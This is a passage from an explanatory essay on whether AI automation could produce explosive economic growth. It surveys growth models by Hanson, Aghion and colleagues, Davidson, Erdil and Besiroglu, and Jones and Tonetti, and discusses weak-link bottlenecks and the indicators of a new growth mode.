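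He also describes a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which begins when machines reach roughly human ability. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and its growth rate rises in proportion to the number of researchers, human or artificial. Money spent on AI buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still. The research community becomes infinite in under five years if the first year's spending adds as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, and in about eleven years if it adds a tenth as many. The model needs a starting rate of progress in computing, but it doesn't need a series of past paradigms or a change of growth mode. As Sandberg points out, it describes a single research community, not technology in general.

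An intelligence explosion could also fail because of diminishing returns in machine design itself. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, observes that exponentially better inputs to chess programs have produced only linear improvement in their play. If machine design works the same way, so that intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it will grow barely faster than linearly. But this comparison depends on how playing strength is measured. The usual chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. It is unclear which scale better reflects a machine's ability to design other machines.

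More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separately examined three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production, instead of using historical curves. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delays, since each round requires only training new models, while chip production has the longest, since it requires building new factories. If software improvements alone were enough for AI to advance explosively, it could do so while chips kept improving at their usual pace and world product, at least at first, kept growing at about 3% a year.

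## When could a fast sector set the pace for the whole economy?

A fast sector can set the pace for the whole economy if its product replaces the inputs that earn most of its income. The sector also has to keep growing quickly once it is large, and the economy must not depend on a slow input that the sector's product cannot replace. Computing has improved quickly for eighty years, but most of the world's income still goes to workers.

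Fast growth is easier for a small sector, because it can take resources from the rest of the economy. Suppose computing uses 3% of the economy's workers and capital, and that this share grows by 20% a year. The share reaches 46% after 15 years and 96% after 19. From then on, computing can grow only through better methods or an increase in the economy's total resources.

### Machines that replace labour

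Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that improving one small sector could not start a new growth mode. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of economic activity. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only make capital much cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of US GDP. Labour is different because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Hanson counted much of the rest as indirect payment for labour, since company profits largely reflect entrepreneurs' earlier efforts.

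Machines have replaced workers for centuries without setting off such a leap. To explain this, Hanson compared jobs to a landscape where higher ground represents tasks in which people have a greater advantage over machines. Improving machines are like a rising sea that covers the lowest ground first. The tasks people still do become more valuable, because most tasks in an economy complement each other. For example, mass production of cars lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised that of machinists and designers.

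Growth would jump if machines reached a point where a small further improvement let them replace people in a huge number of jobs at once. Hanson expected this to happen if the cheapest smart machines were computer emulations of human brains, because their relative strengths would be close to people's. Today's AI systems are not emulations and have different strengths from people, so this part of his argument applies less directly to them.

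Hanson thought growth would speed up once machines could do most important mental tasks as well as people, even if the machines never became any smarter. Factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can produce human ones, and he thought this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of a worker would also start falling as fast as the cost of computing. And a faster-growing economy would spend more on computers, which would make them improve faster still.

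A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let output Y depend on capital K and labour L:

Y = K^0.4 · L^0.6

Suppose that machine workers fully replace human ones and that their number grows by 40% a year, a continuous rate of 33.6%. If capital grows by 3%, output grows at

0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 33.6% ≈ 21%

a year and doubles in a little over three years. A richer economy invests more, so capital speeds up too. Once capital grows as fast as output, the growth rate g satisfies g = 0.4g + 0.6 × 33.6%, which gives 33.6% and a doubling time of about two years. If people invest 24% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and capital starts at three times annual output, growth reaches 25% after five years and 29% after ten.

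In the earlier example, computing made up 5% of output, so the same 40% growth added only 1.7 percentage points to economy-wide growth. It adds more here because computing's product does the work that earns 60% of income.

Some inputs, such as land, can't grow. The table shows what happens if land earns 10% of income, taken from capital's share, or if machines can replace only half of labour and the number of human workers stays fixed.

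| What machine workers replace | Fixed land | Long-run growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labour | none | 33.6% | 2.1 years |
| All labour | 10% of income | 28.8% | 2.4 years |
| Half of labour | none | 16.8% | 4.1 years |
| Half of labour | 10% of income | 14.4% | 4.8 years |

All four results assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means more machines can always make up for a shortage of land or people. With an elasticity of 0.5, if land initially earned 10% of income, output could never exceed ten times its initial level, however many machines there were. The economy would double about three times and then stop growing. Hunting and farming each multiplied world product by a few hundred, so a tenfold increase would be a burst of growth rather than a new growth mode.

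The example is cautious in one respect, because it fixes the growth of machine workers at 40% however rich the economy becomes. Suppose instead that people spend a constant fraction of output on them and that their price falls at the rate d. Their number then grows at g + d. With land earning 10% of income and an elasticity of 1, the growth rate satisfies

g = 0.3g + 0.6(g + d)

so g = 6d. A price that falls by 5% a year is enough for 30% growth. At the recent pace of AI hardware, about 40% a year as a continuous rate, the economy would double every 15 weeks. But capital would have to keep up, which means that the stock of factories, power stations and other equipment would have to grow elevenfold every year. Construction would almost certainly become the slow input long before that.

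### Fast sectors as forerunners

If new growth modes start small, as Hanson suggested, the next one may already be present somewhere in the economy. He named scientific journals, whose number doubled every 15 years, as a possible forerunner of industry. He suggested that industry might have differed from earlier modes by spreading knowledge in a new way, through networks of specialists who write for each other. Before that, knowledge had spread mainly as seeds and tools passed from place to place. But from about 1650 to 1750, the number of journals doubled only every 30 years. Someone in 1750 who used that rate to forecast the industrial economy would have expected it to grow half as fast as it did.

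In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who writes about nanotechnology, used the same idea to forecast the next growth mode. He argued that each jump in growth begins with an advance in handling information, and physical effects follow. Writing and earlier record-keeping prepared the way for farming, as printing and science did for industry. He expected computers and the internet to do the same for the next mode. Since they double in power roughly every year, he thought the economy would eventually double about as fast.

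Hall found some support in the size of past jumps. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. If the next jump is also about a quarter the size of the one before it, growth will become 15 times faster and the doubling time will fall from 15 years to one. He expected the change to take about a decade, sometime between the 2020s and the 2040s.

Hall called his argument a shot in the dark. Nobody knows how fast early record-keeping spread, so scientific publishing is the only forerunner with a measured growth rate to compare with that of the economy that followed. The pattern of shrinking jumps is based on two numbers, and Hall chose it partly because equal jumps would lead to infinite growth in finite time. Full writing systems also appeared thousands of years after the first farms.

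The bigger problem is that many fast sectors were not followed by faster growth in the whole economy. To rise from 0.001% of world product to 1% in fifty years, an industry has to outgrow the economy by about 14 percentage points a year. Nearly every large modern industry must have gone through such a phase. The number of cars registered in the United States rose from about 8,000 in 1900 to about 23 million in 1929, doubling every two and a half years. That is close to the pace of computing, but the American economy did not speed up to match it. Sales growth slowed once most families who wanted a car and could afford one had bought one.

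Railways, telephones, electric power, radio, aircraft and plastics also grew much faster than the economy for a time. Nobody has a complete list, but there must have been dozens of such cases since 1800. None of them has yet led to a new growth mode.

Car use stopped growing quickly once cars had replaced most horses and many trains. Machines that could do nearly any job would not run out of new uses until they had replaced most human labour. So the range of tasks that computers can take over is better evidence about a new growth mode than their doubling time.

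### Models of automation and explosive growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. They start with Joseph Zeira's model, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If machines do a fraction α of all tasks and technology improves at rate g, income per person grows at g / (1 − α). With g at 1%, raising α from one-third to two-thirds doubles growth from 1.5% to 3%. The model fits the twentieth century poorly, because machines took over many tasks while growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly stable.

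To explain this, Aghion and his co-authors used Baumol's cost disease. Suppose the elasticity σ between tasks is below 1, and machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. The products of machines become cheap and lose share, while people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If automation is the only form of progress, growth per person settles at

θ / (1 − σ)

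An economy can get close to full automation without growing any faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows at a steady 2%. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income rises to about a third and stays there. People still earn the other two-thirds when machines do almost everything, because the few tasks left to them are essential.

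Full automation has a very different effect. If machines do every task in production and technology keeps improving, growth accelerates without limit but is finite at every date, as in Nordhaus's model. If they also do all the research, income can become infinite in finite time. With an elasticity of 1, even partial automation can be enough, provided that

η/(1 − α) · β/(1 − φ) > 1

Here α and β are the fractions of production tasks and research tasks, respectively, that machines do. η measures how strongly ideas raise output, and φ, as in Sandberg's equation, measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more.

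With η at 1 and the other three at one half, the left-hand side is 2 and growth explodes. But estimates based on work by Bloom and his colleagues put φ for the whole economy at about −2, far below the 0.8 calculated earlier for transistor counts. With φ at −2, if machines did all the research but only 40% of production, the left-hand side would be 0.56, too low for growth to explode. Machines would also have to do more than two-thirds of production for that to happen.

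Limits on physical processes could prevent explosive growth even if machines did all the work. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face a thermodynamic limit on how much heat they can turn into work. If the economy needs both computation and power, and neither can replace the other, power will determine how fast it grows.

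Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, connected such models to the long history of growth through the loop between population and ideas in Kremer's theory. In the late nineteenth century, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. That broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating. AI systems that could replace people in production and research would restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more of them.

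Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year and found it plausible by 2100, though far from certain. The experts in a survey he cites were much more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But they were shown growth figures only for the twentieth century and were not asked about advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a simple condition for the loop to accelerate. Let r be the long-run percentage rise in productivity when research spending rises by 1%. Let β now stand for the share of income earned by inputs that the economy can produce more of. If research spending and those inputs grow as fast as output, each 1% of growth in output leads to a further r + β per cent. Growth therefore accelerates if

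r + β > 1

They take a value of 0.32 for r from Bloom and his colleagues. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the sum of capital's share and r is 0.72, which is consistent with modern economies not accelerating. If machines replaced all labour and only land, with 10% of income, could not grow, the sum would be 1.22.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any technological progress. If labour earns 70% of income and AI can do all of it, this happens when

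c ≤ s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars

where s is the fraction of output that people invest and c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. They estimated c at about 15,000 dollars, from the price of hardware and a guess that a human brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a rich country. If a machine worker cost 60,000 dollars, it would have to invest 53%, and if one cost 5,000 dollars, only 9%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do a worker's whole job with about as much computation as the brain uses.

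Erdil and Besiroglu describe a related model, published by Hanson in 2001, in which output grows by 4.3% a year until machine intelligence spreads, and then by about 40% a year, roughly the rate at which computing improves. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds were about even that widespread automation would be followed by explosive growth this century. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed a wide range of models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and also concluded that growth would speed up dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines.

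Automating AI research may cause explosive growth before machines can do most other work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research field, such as software, speeds up research in others, such as hardware, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

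Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% increase in computing power for research eventually makes software 0.6% more efficient, hardware 0.3% more efficient and the budget for computers 0.2% larger. No single response would sustain the process, but together they increase computing power by a further 1.1%, so each round is larger than the last. If the economy did not respond by enlarging the budget, the total would be 0.9% and the process would fade. A fast sector could therefore need only a little help from the rest of the economy to cross the threshold.

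### Weak links

Most predictions of explosive growth assume that machines can replace people at every task, or that plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that a machine can fully replace a person at a given task, but that the elasticity of substitution between different tasks is only 0.3. They call the slow, essential tasks weak links. If machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities, output would rise by a factor of

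(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of costs that those tasks account for beforehand. Jones and Tonetti applied the formula to software and to half of all work, and the last two rows of the table extend it.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Mental work (33%) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
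| 90% of costs | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% of costs | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, unlimited free software would make the economy less than 1% larger. At 0.75, the same model allows enormous gains well before automation is complete. The low value is reasonable but not settled. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between about 0.3 and 0.7 for capital and labour. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks.

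Jones and Tonetti also used their model to explain past growth. They estimated that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. This fast improvement kept raising total output only because machines also kept taking over tasks from people. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity, because the machines' work would have become so cheap that its share of costs fell almost to zero.

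The estimates depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They used ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. If automation advanced half as fast as ChatGPT's output indicates, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti simulated a future economy in which AI helps produce both goods and ideas. If machines improve at the rate they have across American business, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that second case, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. If 5% of tasks always needed people, unlimited machines for the other 95%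 would raise output by a factor of 3.6. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

Whether growth eventually explodes in their model depends on the strength of the feedback between automation and new ideas, which is roughly

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43x) / 3%

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth can explode if Φ is above 1, which requires x to be above about 1.75%. The simulation based on all businesses starts with an x of 1.7%, just below that threshold, and the one based on computers starts with 4%. A small error in measuring automation could therefore change the long-run forecast from steady growth to an explosion, though near the threshold the explosion would take a very long time.

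Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones nevertheless thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth. He expects the large gains to come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

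Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to views about weak links. But the speed of automation matters just as much. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% by then, expecting machines to take over human work earlier than Jones assumes.

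Under steady automation, the growth rate is θ / (1 − σ), where θ is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining tasks every year, or half of them every three years. That is twelve times the rate in the simulation based on all businesses. If machines took over 4% a year, the rate for computers, automation alone would give growth of just under 6%. Someone who expects AI to be able to do most jobs within a decade can accept a very low elasticity and still expect explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues similarly found that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

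Slow tasks can hold back research too. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, infinitely productive AI that performs 90% of the tasks makes a field ten times as productive, but if it performs half of them, output only doubles. Software research, which needs few physical experiments, could therefore speed up far more than research on medicines.

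Even when AI can do every research task, adding more researchers may not help much. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that standard growth models assume each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. But researchers have to divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. A million AI scientists could design better drug trials, but they could not learn a drug's five-year effects in a month. Epoch AI still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, but the standard models may predict it too early.

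### Signs of a new growth mode

If computing were starting a new growth mode, its share of income would rise even as its prices fell. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of income in American business rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers kept improving, but their prices fell faster than their use grew. A long rise well beyond 4.3% would show that people were finding valuable new uses for computers faster than computing prices were falling.

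Software and AI services should count towards this share, because much of the income from AI may go to the companies that sell it rather than to the owners of hardware. Spending on new data centres should not, since companies can build them long before the centres earn anything. The speed of the rise matters too. If the ratio of computing's income to all other income grew by 10% a year from its present level, computing would take about 36 years to earn half of all income. At 30% a year, it would take about 13 years.

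A new mode would also make the economy less dependent on human work. It would be better to track this by the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and whether it is rising towards the 21% that explosive growth would require, than by labour's share of income. Labour's share is unreliable because in the model of Aghion and colleagues it stays at two-thirds while machines take over nearly all tasks. Surveys of AI use are also inadequate, because a worker who uses AI every day may still be essential to the result. Stronger evidence would be companies that expand their output many times over without needing more people anywhere, including at their suppliers.

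Eventually, total growth would have to speed up and stay fast. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive only if world product in one year is at least 30% above its previous peak, so a recovery from a slump does not qualify. Even growth above the post-war peak rate of 4.9% a year would be unlikely to come from another fast paradigm within one sector if it lasted more than a decade and catch-up by poorer countries did not explain it.

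These signs are much more informative together than separately. In the late 1990s, American productivity growth and computers' share of income both rose, but people remained essential to most work, and neither rise lasted. Rapid automation without faster growth would suggest that weak links were still holding the economy back.

Faster total growth is likely to be the last sign to appear. In the simulations based on all American businesses, the paths to explosive growth and to near-stagnation cannot be told apart for about 75 years. The faster simulation, based on the computer industry, is easier to test. Its income per person grows by 4.2% a year at the start, in 2020, and by more than 6% in 2030. The American economy is growing by about 2.2% a year, even before adjusting for population growth, so it is not on that path now and would have to accelerate sharply to join it by 2030.
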